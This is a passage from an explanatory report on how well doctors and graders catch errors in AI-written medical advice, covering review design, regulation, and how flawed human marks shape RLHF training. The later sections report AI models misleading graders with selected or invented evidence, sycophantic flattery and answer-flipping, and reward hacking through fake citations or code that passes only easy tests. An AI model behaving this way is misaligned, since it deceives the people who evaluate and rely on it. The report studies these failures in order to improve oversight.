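As with the Moses illusion, people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists who study visual search, such as luggage screening, call this the prevalence effect. Nobody appears to have measured it in doctors reading AI text.

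Signal detection theory shows that rarity can have a large effect even if readers remain just as able to see errors. Imagine a doctor with a d' of 1.4, about the same as the imaginary graders A and B, who wants to be right about as many texts as possible. When flawed texts are rare, a faint suspicion is usually mistaken, so this doctor should need more evidence before flagging anything. If p is the share of flawed texts, the best criterion is c = ln[(1 − p)/p] ÷ d', which gives these results:

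| Share of texts that are flawed | Errors caught | Sound texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 24% |
| 20% | 39% | 5% |
| 10% | 19% | 1% |
| 5% | 8% | 0.3% |

The catch rate falls from 76% to 8% even though the doctor's d' is the same in every row. Real readers probably don't adjust this far, and they shouldn't, because the calculation treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. If missing an error is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion when 10% of the texts are flawed is the same as in the first row, and the doctor should still catch 76%. Readers who worry mainly about time wasted on false alarms will flag fewer texts and catch fewer errors.

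Even if reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as AI systems improve, fewer errors may get through in total because the systems would make fewer. But a hospital that tested its reviewers on a set of texts in which half had errors would probably overestimate the share they catch in daily work, where errors are rarer.

A realistic test in which only 5% of texts are flawed needs 400 texts to show a grader 20 errors. Running two tests is more practical. The first has equal numbers of flawed and sound texts, and the organiser uses it to compare graders by d', a measure of how well they tell the two apart that depends much less on how common errors are. Graders should not learn the proportion in advance.

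The second test takes place during reviewers' ordinary work. They agree beforehand to receive occasional planted errors but don't know when these will appear, and the software stops the errors from reaching a patient or a medical record. If one in every 50 drafts contains a planted error, a doctor who reviews 20 drafts a day will see 20 planted errors in ten working weeks.

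## Organising clinical review so that it does not rest on one expert's reading

In most of the experiments so far, doctors missed more errors in AI text than they caught. A hospital therefore can't make AI advice safe just by asking one specialist to read and sign it, yet the rules for clinical AI rely heavily on that one reader.

### What the rules expect of the reviewer

State medical boards in the United States license and discipline doctors, and the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) writes policies to guide them. FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) makes the physician ultimately responsible for using AI and accountable for any harm that results. Physicians should be able to explain why they followed AI advice, and if they depart from it, they should write down the reason and be ready to defend it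 if the patient does badly. They must also review any records that AI helps to write.

If doctors have to give a reason only when they disagree with the AI, disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. That gives them a reason to approve answers they are unsure about, which lets more errors through. A hospital can reduce the imbalance by asking for a one-line reason whether they agree or disagree.

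Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.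 The regulation also softened a duty already in force, so organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it. The medical rules may change again because, according to Mondaq, the European Commission has separately proposed making the medical device regulations the main regime for AI devices.

Under the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), decision support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it meets four criteria. One is that health professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time for such a review. FDA's definition of automation bias includes both following wrong advice and failing to act because the software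 did not prompt it. For example, a doctor might not treat tuberculosis because the chatbot never mentioned it.

The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on some software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Such software could easily make the mistake in the Hong Kong tuberculosis case, and the doctor who reads its advice would be the main safeguard. The guidance also considers whether a doctor could review the advice, but a doctor who can review it may still miss its errors. None of these American or European rules specifies what share of errors reviewers must catch.

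### Training leaves much of the bias in place

A hospital will probably try training its staff first. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a trial that *NEJM AI* published in April 2026. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary references. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

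The physicians given sound recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% of cases. Those given some flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%, and their first-choice diagnoses were right in 76.1% of cases. The difference between the groups understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases contained no planted error. If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, first-choice accuracy on the altered ones fell by about 29 percentage points, to around 62%. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger.

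This trial can't show whether training reduces automation bias, because it had no untrained physicians. Its registration, *Trust or Verify?*, describes only two groups, one with planted errors and one without. Ashoo concludes from the trial that training made no difference, but training may have halved the bias or done nothing. The trial does show that a great deal of bias remained after 20 hours of training, so a hospital shouldn't treat a certificate as proof that a reviewer can catch errors.

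A trial of the training itself would need four groups: trained and untrained physicians, each given either sound or flawed advice. If scores varied as much as they did here, it would need roughly 240 physicians to have a good chance of detecting that training halves the damage from flawed advice. A hospital can check more cheaply by giving its own staff a planted-error test before and after the course, with different texts each time.

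Showing physicians a warning as they read AI advice may also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was wrong in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case that combined ratings from three language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both cues, the trial can't show which one helped.

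### Whether the doctor or the AI should go first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) compared two sequences for using a customised GPT-4 system with 70 US physicians, 39 of them residents. One group read the system's analysis before giving their own. The other first answered with ordinary resources, entered their answers into the system, and then read its analysis. In both groups, the system then listed the points of agreement and disagreement between its analysis and the physician's, with a short critique of each diagnosis.

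| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Physicians with AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Physicians with AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Chance could easily explain the difference between the two orders. But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

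The AI in this trial was usually right and the researchers planted no errors, which may explain why the results seem to favour showing the AI's opinion first. Physicians who defer to a system that scores 87% will do well on average, whether or not they can spot its mistakes. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, wrong advice did more damage when people saw it before deciding for themselves, so a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch errors should have them decide first.

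This order also shows when the AI makes physicians' answers worse. Among the physicians who answered first, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they read the AI's opinion. In the other group, nobody could count such changes because there was no record of what the physicians would have decided alone. People can't be relied on to report these changes either. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Their rankings improved in 65 cases and got worse in 26, but the students did not reliably know whether the chatbot had helped or harmed them.

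Everett and colleagues also found that their arrangement let the physician's answers influence the AI's second opinion. In a comparison of 29 cases from each group, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases where it had seen the physician's answers and 3% of those where it had not. This may partly explain why the group whose AI had seen the answers did less well on next steps. If a hospital has the doctor write down a judgement first and gives the AI only the case, the two opinions should be independent, though the trial did not test that arrangement.

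### Explanations are a weak safeguard

Explanations can help a doctor see why advice is wrong, or make the wrong advice more convincing. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians received predictions from a systematically biased AI model. Their accuracy was 61.7% with the predictions alone and 63.9% with explanations added, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, explanations from a language model made wrong predictions more damaging for lay people.

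Some researchers use "oversight paradox" for this second effect, in which explanations lead people to follow an AI more closely. A hospital can respond to that effect by shortening or hiding the explanations. The Hong Kong paradox needs different remedies because it concerns the reader's experience.

As Ashoo points out, a model also generates the explanation for its advice, so the explanation may not accurately describe how the model reached that advice. Facts from the patient's record are more useful to a reviewer than an argument, because the reviewer can check them. The FDA recommends that software show the relevant patient information and point out missing or unexpected data. In the tuberculosis case, showing the spinal fluid results and the recorded exposure beside the proposed drugs would give the doctor a better chance of noticing the gap than further argument for the antibiotics.

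### When the AI repeats the doctor's mistake

When a doctor tells a chatbot what they already think, the chatbot can repeat their error and appear to confirm it. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested eight families of models, in 21 versions and settings, on 61 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model analysed a case first without and then with a clinician's reasoning. That reasoning was expert in one condition, while in another it omitted the correct diagnosis and included next steps that an inexperienced clinician might suggest, some of them harmful.

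The misleading reasoning reduced the rate at which the models listed the correct diagnosis by an average of 5.4 percentage points. The rate fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, but seven of the 21 versions showed no statistically significant fall. Expert reasoning raised the rate by 20.4 points, although the models could achieve much of that gain by copying the answer from the expert's list.

Of the recommendations that could lead to a patient's death, the models also repeated an average of 32% at least once in 20 runs, but only 5% in more than half of the runs. The first figure overstates the risk for a doctor who asks once, and the second leaves out recommendations that a model repeated less often. The published percentages are consistent with a total of just 27 such recommendations, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

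Arguing with a chatbot is a poor way to find out who is right. When GPT-4o was wrong and a simulated clinician argued for the correct diagnosis, it changed its answer every time. But it also changed its answer 97% of the time when it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, so its agreement was almost worthless as evidence. GPT-5 with reasoning switched on changed its answer in about 27% of disputes when it was wrong and 6% or 7% when it was right, so its agreement multiplied the odds that the clinician was right by about four. Newer models have since appeared, and a hospital would need to test the one it uses.

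Lopez and colleagues suggest several remedies. In the three models they tried, telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered most of the accuracy lost to misleading reasoning. Running each case 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs removed most of the harmful steps, but also about a fifth of the helpful ones. For models that agree too readily, they recommend asking for the AI's analysis before entering any human reasoning. This requires no extra resources, and the doctor can still decide first, provided that the judgement is kept in a separate record rather than entered in the chat.

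An experienced specialist who has not thought of tuberculosis in case 11 might ask a chatbot to comment on a plan for ordinary bacterial meningitis. If the chatbot improves the doses and approves the rest, the record will seem to show two opinions in favour of the plan, when there was only one.

### What a second reviewer adds

The same problem arises with two human reviewers. Suppose an AI system makes a serious error in 5% of the notes it drafts, and a reviewer catches 40% of those errors. Of 1,000 notes, 50 contain an error. The reviewer catches 20, and the other 30, or 3% of all notes, go into patients' records. How much a second reviewer with the same catch rate helps depends on whether the two tend to miss the same errors:

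| Arrangement | Errors caught, of 50 | Errors that pass | Share of all notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 | 30 | 3.0% |
| Two reviewers who miss the same errors | 20 | 30 | 3.0% |
| Two reviewers whose misses are partly linked | 26 | 24 | 2.4% |
| Two independent reviewers | 32 | 18 | 1.8% |

If each reviewer misses a share m of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is m² + ρm(1 − m). Here m is 0.6, and the third row assumes a correlation of 0.5. If the correlation is 1, the second reviewer misses the same errors as the first and so catches nothing new, however conscientious they are.

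Two specialists from the same department who review the same draft may be far from independent, especially if the second can see that the first has approved it. The second reviewer should read the patient's record and write down the main points before opening the draft, without seeing the first reviewer's verdict. Different backgrounds also help, as they do on a grading panel. If one reviewer is a trainee, both should submit their verdicts before they talk, because a junior doctor may be reluctant to contradict a senior one.

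When the specialist and the other reviewer disagree, someone should check the record. If the specialist's opinion automatically wins, the hospital pays for a second reading that adds no protection.

Having a second reviewer read 1,000 notes at two minutes each would take 33 hours. Even an independent reviewer would catch only 12 more errors, which is nearly three hours of reading for each error. It is more efficient to have the second reviewer read only the notes most likely to contain serious errors. If a fifth of the notes, such as those that start a new drug or concern a severe infection, contain half of the serious errors, the reviewer could read those in under seven hours and catch six more errors, at just over an hour each.

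A better AI system may cost less than a second reading. If it errs in 3% of notes instead of 5%, the share of notes with an error that a single reviewer misses also falls to 1.8%, assuming the reviewer still catches 40% of errors when they are rarer.

### A routine for everyday use

These findings suggest a routine for AI advice about a patient's diagnosis or treatment. No trial has tested it as a whole.

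1. Before opening the AI's answer, the doctor records the most likely diagnosis, the most dangerous one that the findings make plausible, and the steps that can't wait. Two or three lines are enough. In case 11, one of those lines should be about tuberculosis.
2. The AI receives the case without the doctor's judgement. The software saves the answer unedited, with the date and the version of the model.
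3. The doctor checks the facts that could do the most damage against their original source. These include allergies, kidney function, drug doses, laboratory results and the organism's resistance to antibiotics. The doctor also looks in the answer for each urgent step from the first list, because rereading the AI's prose won't reveal what it left out.
4. The doctor records the final decision and a one-line reason, whether or not it follows the AI.

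If the hospital records the doctor's first judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision, it can count how often the AI corrected a doctor and how often it misled one. It can also see which doctors never change the AI's answers. A doctor who accepts 200 answers in a row may have an excellent AI system or may have stopped reading them, and the hospital can find out which by planting errors in the doctor's ordinary work.

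The hospital should also count the cases in which doctors wrongly change sound AI advice, because looking only for missed errors would not reveal them. According to Medical Economics, many people override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and the tendency is strongest among highly trained experts, although the Hong Kong specialists seemed to do the opposite.

Planted errors show how well reviewers catch mistakes, but the hospital also needs to know how many real errors they miss. Suppose it decides that no more than 1% of signed notes may contain a serious error. Every three months, doctors from outside the department check 300 randomly chosen notes against the full records. If the true rate is 1%, they should find about three notes with serious errors, and they would find seven or more only about 3% of the time. If the true rate is 3%, as in the example with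 one reviewer, they would find seven or more about 80% of the time. Seven such notes is therefore a reasonable threshold for withdrawing the tool.

The auditors will miss some errors too, so their sample should include a few planted errors, and the share they catch can be used to correct their count. Even a perfect auditor who finds no errors in 300 notes can't rule out a true error rate of about 1%.

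The hospital should set the threshold before it introduces the tool, while nobody depends on it yet. It should also suspend the tool at once if an error seriously harms a patient, and repeat the audit whenever the supplier changes the model. If too many errors get through but reviewers still catch their usual share of planted errors, the AI has probably become worse. If reviewers are catching a smaller share of the planted errors, they may have too much to read.

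### Whether checking costs more time than the AI saves

Ashoo objects that a doctor who verifies an AI answer properly may have to do most of the work the AI was supposed to save. Checking that a cited source exists and contains the claim is usually quick. Judging whether the model has interpreted the source correctly takes much longer, and deciding whether its conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient takes longer still. Skipping these checks is risky. Ashoo cites a 2026 study of medical assessments by GPT-5 and two older models in which the evidence support rate was only 60% to 65%.

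The objection is largely right for difficult consultations. To see that the plan in case 11 leaves out tuberculosis, a doctor has to work out what might be wrong with the patient, which is most of the consultation. AI will save little time in such cases if the doctor reviews its answer properly. It may still be worth using as a second opinion, since the physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues scored about seven points higher after consulting it. But the hospital should then budget for it as extra work that improves care.

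Other tasks are much quicker to check than to do. A doctor who has just seen a patient can check a draft note against what they remember of the visit, which is probably why clinicians in the children's emergency department removed most of the unsupported additions from their drafts. If a note takes ten minutes to write and four to check, the AI saves six minutes. A manager who allows only two minutes per note saves two more by halving the check, but the doctor who signs the note is still responsible for any errors left in it.

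## Using expert marks to train and test AI systems

When a developer uses doctors' marks to train a chatbot, an error that a doctor misses can affect every answer the chatbot later gives to similar questions, whereas an error a doctor misses in a draft note puts one patient at risk.

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes it in three steps. First, people evaluate a set of answers, often by choosing the better of two. Next, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices and gives each new answer a score, called its reward. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get higher rewards. People are too slow and expensive to score every answer during training, so the reward model does it instead, and it misses the kinds of errors they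 miss.

### How a missed error earns a reward

Suppose a chatbot gives two answers to case 11, the Hong Kong patient with possible tuberculosis of the nervous system. One is polished but leaves out tuberculosis, and the other covers it but is clumsily written. Suppose also that every grader who notices the omission chooses the clumsy answer, and 80% of those who don't notice it choose the polished one.

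If 30% of graders notice, the sound answer wins 30% of comparisons from them and another 14% from the rest (a fifth of 70%), which makes 44%. The flawed answer wins the other 56%. Reward models commonly set the difference between two rewards equal to the logarithm of these odds:

reward of flawed answer − reward of sound answer = ln(0.56 ÷ 0.44) = 0.24

Training can turn this small lead into a large difference in how often the chatbot gives each answer. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour, and a setting called β (beta) controls the size of the penalty. If training works perfectly, it multiplies the original odds of the flawed answer by e^(reward difference ÷ β). With β at 0.1, a lead of 0.24 multiplies the odds by about 11. A chatbot that originally gave each answer half the time would then give the flawed one 92% of the time.

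| Graders who notice the omission | Comparisons the flawed answer wins | Its lead in reward | How often the trained chatbot gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 0.58 | 99.7% |
| 30% | 56% | 0.24 | 92% |
| 37.5% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | 40% | −0.41 | 2% |

In this example, training nearly removes the error if half the graders notice it, but entrenches it if fewer than 37.5% do. The primary care physicians who edited AI-written replies to patients caught only about a third of the flawed drafts.

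The percentages are invented, and a real reward model learns from many cases at once, so training might still discourage an omission that graders missed in one of them. But researchers do study this kind of amplification. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes conditions under which people's preferences bias the reward, which later changes the model's behaviour. It is about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

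Leniency does little harm in this kind of training, because a grader who adds a point to every answer still picks the same winner, unless both answers reach the top of the scale and tie. The grader's sensitivity to errors matters more. If the Hong Kong specialists were merely lenient, their comparisons would train a chatbot as well as the trainees' would, but if they overlooked missing treatments, they would teach it to leave treatments out.

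### Assertive answers and misleading arguments

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found signs of this problem in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They asked one group of crowdworkers to rate AI answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality and another group to mark specific errors. A refusal to answer lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

They then instructed the models to write either assertively or cautiously, and checked a sample of answers for errors themselves. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the answer was assertive. Cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims, yet the crowdworkers thought they contained more. Across all answers, assertiveness and overall quality ratings correlated at 0.68, though this doesn't show which caused which. The crowdworkers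 were not experts in the subjects, so specialists might be less swayed by an assertive tone.

Wen and colleagues tested the effects of RLHF. A small language model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and 35 people hired through a freelancing site had three minutes to judge each one. After RLHF, the model's answers were hardly more accurate, but people approved more of them. In one version of the experiment, the share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. In a similar experiment with computer programs, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, again with little improvement in correctness.

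The stories were about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments) long and would take most people more than 15 minutes to read. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a more serious problem in the code. The reward models never received the stories, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right. The chatbot received stories cut so short that at least 86% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

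Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups with the full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the cuts can't fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how many wrong answers people would approve after the corrected training.

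The dispute narrows the original result, but the result is still useful. Training on approval is most likely to produce persuasive errors when neither the chatbot nor its graders have the evidence they need. The medical equivalent would be asking doctors to compare treatment plans without the patient's record. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) cites the same experiment to support a theory about sudden changes in model behaviour, but it relies on the disputed figures, so it isn't further evidence for them.

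Released products have had related failures. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of the chatbot encouraging a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval has misled people in practice, but attribute this to training on users' reactions, which differ from paid graders' marks.

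Specialists' marks can also depend on an answer's length. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers in their own specialties, with a median time of 127 seconds per comparison. Each of the four AI systems won more often than it lost on accuracy when its answer was the longer one. GPT-5.5, whose answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons, came last on all five qualities judged. The longer answers may have been better, but a reward model trained on these comparisons would probably learn to favour length.

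### AI models as graders

Because specialists are expensive and miss errors, developers increasingly use another AI model to grade answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 healthcare studies that did this. The median agreement between AI graders and experts was 83%. The median Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.78, and the median correlation with experts' scores was 0.69. Each median comes from only 10 to 13 studies.

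An AI judge's measured agreement with experts depends partly on how agreement is defined and what material is used in the test. In one study in the review, an AI judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. In another, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked ordinary medical concepts and 0.24 when it checked concepts the researchers had altered. Testing such a judge only on unaltered material would reveal little about how it handles errors.

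Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026), in *CLEXEVAL*, tested AI judges on answers that were known to be bad. Two physicians and two senior medical interns scored chatbots' reasoning about rare diseases, and the researchers collected 142 answers that had received very low scores. Four AI models then graded these answers with the full case and the correct diagnosis in front of them:

| AI judge | Bad answers it passed |
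|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 of 142 (47.9%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 80 of 141 (56.7%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 126 of 142 (88.7%) |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model | 138 of 138 (100%) |

Even the strictest judge, which had the answer key, passed nearly half of the bad answers. One reason may be that the judges read the chatbots' reasoning as well as their final answers. In 68.6% of GPT-4o-mini's wrong diagnoses, the right diagnosis appeared somewhere in its reasoning but not in its conclusion. A judge may give credit for the right disease wherever it appears in the text, much as a specialist might supply a missing step.

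All four judges were small or older models, so the percentages don't describe the best judges now available. The test also contained no sound answers, so it can't show whether GPT-4o-mini was better than the others at recognising errors or just harsher.

The point-of-care study used stronger judges, which generally agreed with the specialists on the best system but not on the order of the rest. Ranking four systems on five qualities means ordering 30 pairs, six for each quality. The published correlations imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro ordered 22 of these pairs the same way as the specialists, Claude Opus 4.8 ordered 19 and GPT-5.5 ordered 12. Guessing would match 15 on average. A jury that combined the judges matched only 14.

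These results make the AI judges look somewhat worse than they were. For example, the specialists rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy, so a judge that reversed their order made no important mistake. The specialists' rankings are also an imperfect standard. OpenEvidence ran the survey, its own clinical tool ranked first, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed the evaluation. Agreement between two specialists who saw the same pair of answers was also limited, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of no more than 0.38 on any quality.

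An AI judge can therefore disagree with specialists because it is wrong, because they are wrong, or because the answers are about equally good. It can also agree with them because both make the same mistake. Li and colleagues warn that a judge from the same family as the chatbot it grades may share the chatbot's gaps in knowledge. An organiser should test AI judges as strictly as human graders, using planted errors, sound answers and a reference standard that neither the judge nor the chatbot produced.

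### AI critics that help a human grader

An AI model can point out possible errors and leave the final mark to a person. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to comment on computer code written by ChatGPT. They tested it on code to which paid contractors had added subtle bugs.

Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, spent about 50 minutes reviewing each piece of code. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT each caught substantially more of the bugs than these contractors did, but both models also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete or edit them wrote much more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. They also raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone.

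McAleese and colleagues then ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a human grader had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critic's comment. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second grader reread "flawless" answers without comments, only 6% received a similarly poor rating.

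The critic was clearly useful, but the comparison exaggerates its effect on any one answer, because the critic had already picked out suspicious answers, while the people who graded answers a second time without its help read ordinary ones. Some of the 24% may also have been sound answers that the reviewer marked down because of a convincing comment. In the other 76%, the comment made no substantial difference.

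A medical critic would need a different design from CriticGPT, which attached each comment to a passage quoted from the answer. An omission, the most common kind of severe error in the NOHARM benchmark, has no passage to quote. The critic would first have to list what the case requires and then check the answer for each item. Some of the newer systems that Li and colleagues reviewed move in this direction by using separate models to check for fabrications and omissions.

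It is also uncertain how much critics improve training. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would produce a better chatbot, but did not test this by training one chatbot with critics' help and one without. They warn that a critic can remove some human biases and introduce others. If a critic makes the same mistake thousands of times, the reward model will learn that mistake more reliably than many people's scattered mistakes.

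### When the AI knows more than the grader

On some tasks, when a competent grader and an AI system disagree, the grader is now more likely than the AI to be wrong. Until now, such disagreements have usually looked like evidence against the AI.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study published in *Science* in October 2026. The AI system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

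The Korean news report *'Better than a doctor'* (Park, 2026) adds that there were 304 of the very hard cases and that physicians without references solved 22%. It also relays the objection that a hospital would normally give such cases to a specialist or a team, not a generalist. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Even so, the gap is large enough to matter for grading, because many evaluations use doctors who don't specialise in the subject.

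Suppose a physician from this study graded the AI by rejecting every diagnosis that differed from their own. On the very hard cases, the AI was right 83% of the time and the physician only 36%. If both rates apply to the same cases, the physician would have the correct diagnosis in at most 43% of the cases the AI got right (36/83), and so would reject at least 57% of the AI's correct answers. For the emergency cases, the physician would reject at least 41% of them.

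By the same figures, in hard cases where only one of the two was right, it was the AI at least 79% of the time. The AI got 17% of all hard cases wrong. Even if the physician got every one of those right, the AI alone would have been right in another 64%.

Real graders should do better than this, since recognising a good diagnosis in a clear explanation is easier than thinking of it unaided. But a grader who accepts unfamiliar diagnoses because the explanation is convincing will also accept some wrong ones. Experts can therefore overrate flawed answers and underrate correct ones in the same evaluation. These errors may cancel out in an average mark, since a panel that wrongly approves ten answers and wrongly rejects ten others still approves the right number.

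A chatbot trained on those marks learns to give the answer that the grader believes. It may also learn to change its answer when someone objects. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, although the question contains no evidence that the answer is wrong. The paper suggests that models trained on human feedback treat a challenge as a sign of error. If a specialist questions a correct diagnosis, the chatbot might then apologize and replace it with a worse one.

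One response is to have physicians write marking criteria in advance instead of judging finished answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes HealthBench, a test with 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI developed with the help of 262 physicians in 60 countries. Its criteria list specific points an answer should or shouldn't contain. They also reveal weaknesses that don't show in an average score. Leading models doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third lower.

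Criteria written in advance make omissions easier to catch, but graders can't use them to credit a good idea that none of the physicians had. Partly for this reason, the point-of-care study avoided fixed criteria and had specialists compare whole answers. Specialists can then reward a better idea, but only if they recognise it as better. A sensible approach is to start with criteria and let graders propose additions, which other doctors check against the evidence before anyone changes a mark.

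An organiser should handle other disagreements similarly. Someone who knows neither the grader's name nor which view came from the AI should compare both views with the patient's record and the best sources. If the AI is right in 40 of 50 disagreements, the panel's low marks are a poor guide to where the AI fails. The tuberculosis answer in case 11 would still be faulty, as the patient's record clearly shows.

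### What developers can check without relying on opinion

Some parts of an AI answer have a check that doesn't depend on how the answer strikes a grader:

| Task | Independent check | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a disease | A biopsy, a definitive test or later follow-up | Whether the diagnosis was reasonable on the evidence available at the time |
| Supporting a claim with a source | Opening the source and finding the claim | Whether the source is reliable and applies to this patient |
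| Calculating a dose | Repeating the calculation | Whether the patient should have the drug |
| Writing medical software | Running tests, or formally proving that the program meets its specification | Whether the specification describes what is safe |
| Planning treatment for an unusual patient | Checking individual facts, such as allergies | Most of the plan |
| Explaining bad news to a patient | Checking the medical facts | Whether the explanation is clear and kind |

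Developers can reward a chatbot for passing these checks instead of for looking good, but only if they carry out the checks. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that only checking can distinguish an answer that is sourced from one that just looks sourced, and that training on preferences skips this expensive step. A grader who doesn't open a plausible reference may reward an invented one.

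A check also has to cover enough of the task. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward depended on only the two simplest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. The model learned to write programs that passed the simple tests but were still wrong. A formal proof avoids this weakness by covering every input the specification allows, but it can't reveal a danger the specification leaves out.

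Treatment plans for complicated patients are the hardest to check this way, because the patient's outcome is a poor guide to whether the advice was good. Developers therefore still need expert judgement to train and test AI on such plans, but hiring more experts of the same kind won't make up for an error that most of them miss. If 30% of graders notice the missing tuberculosis treatment, the group will still prefer the polished answer in about 56% of comparisons, however large the group is.
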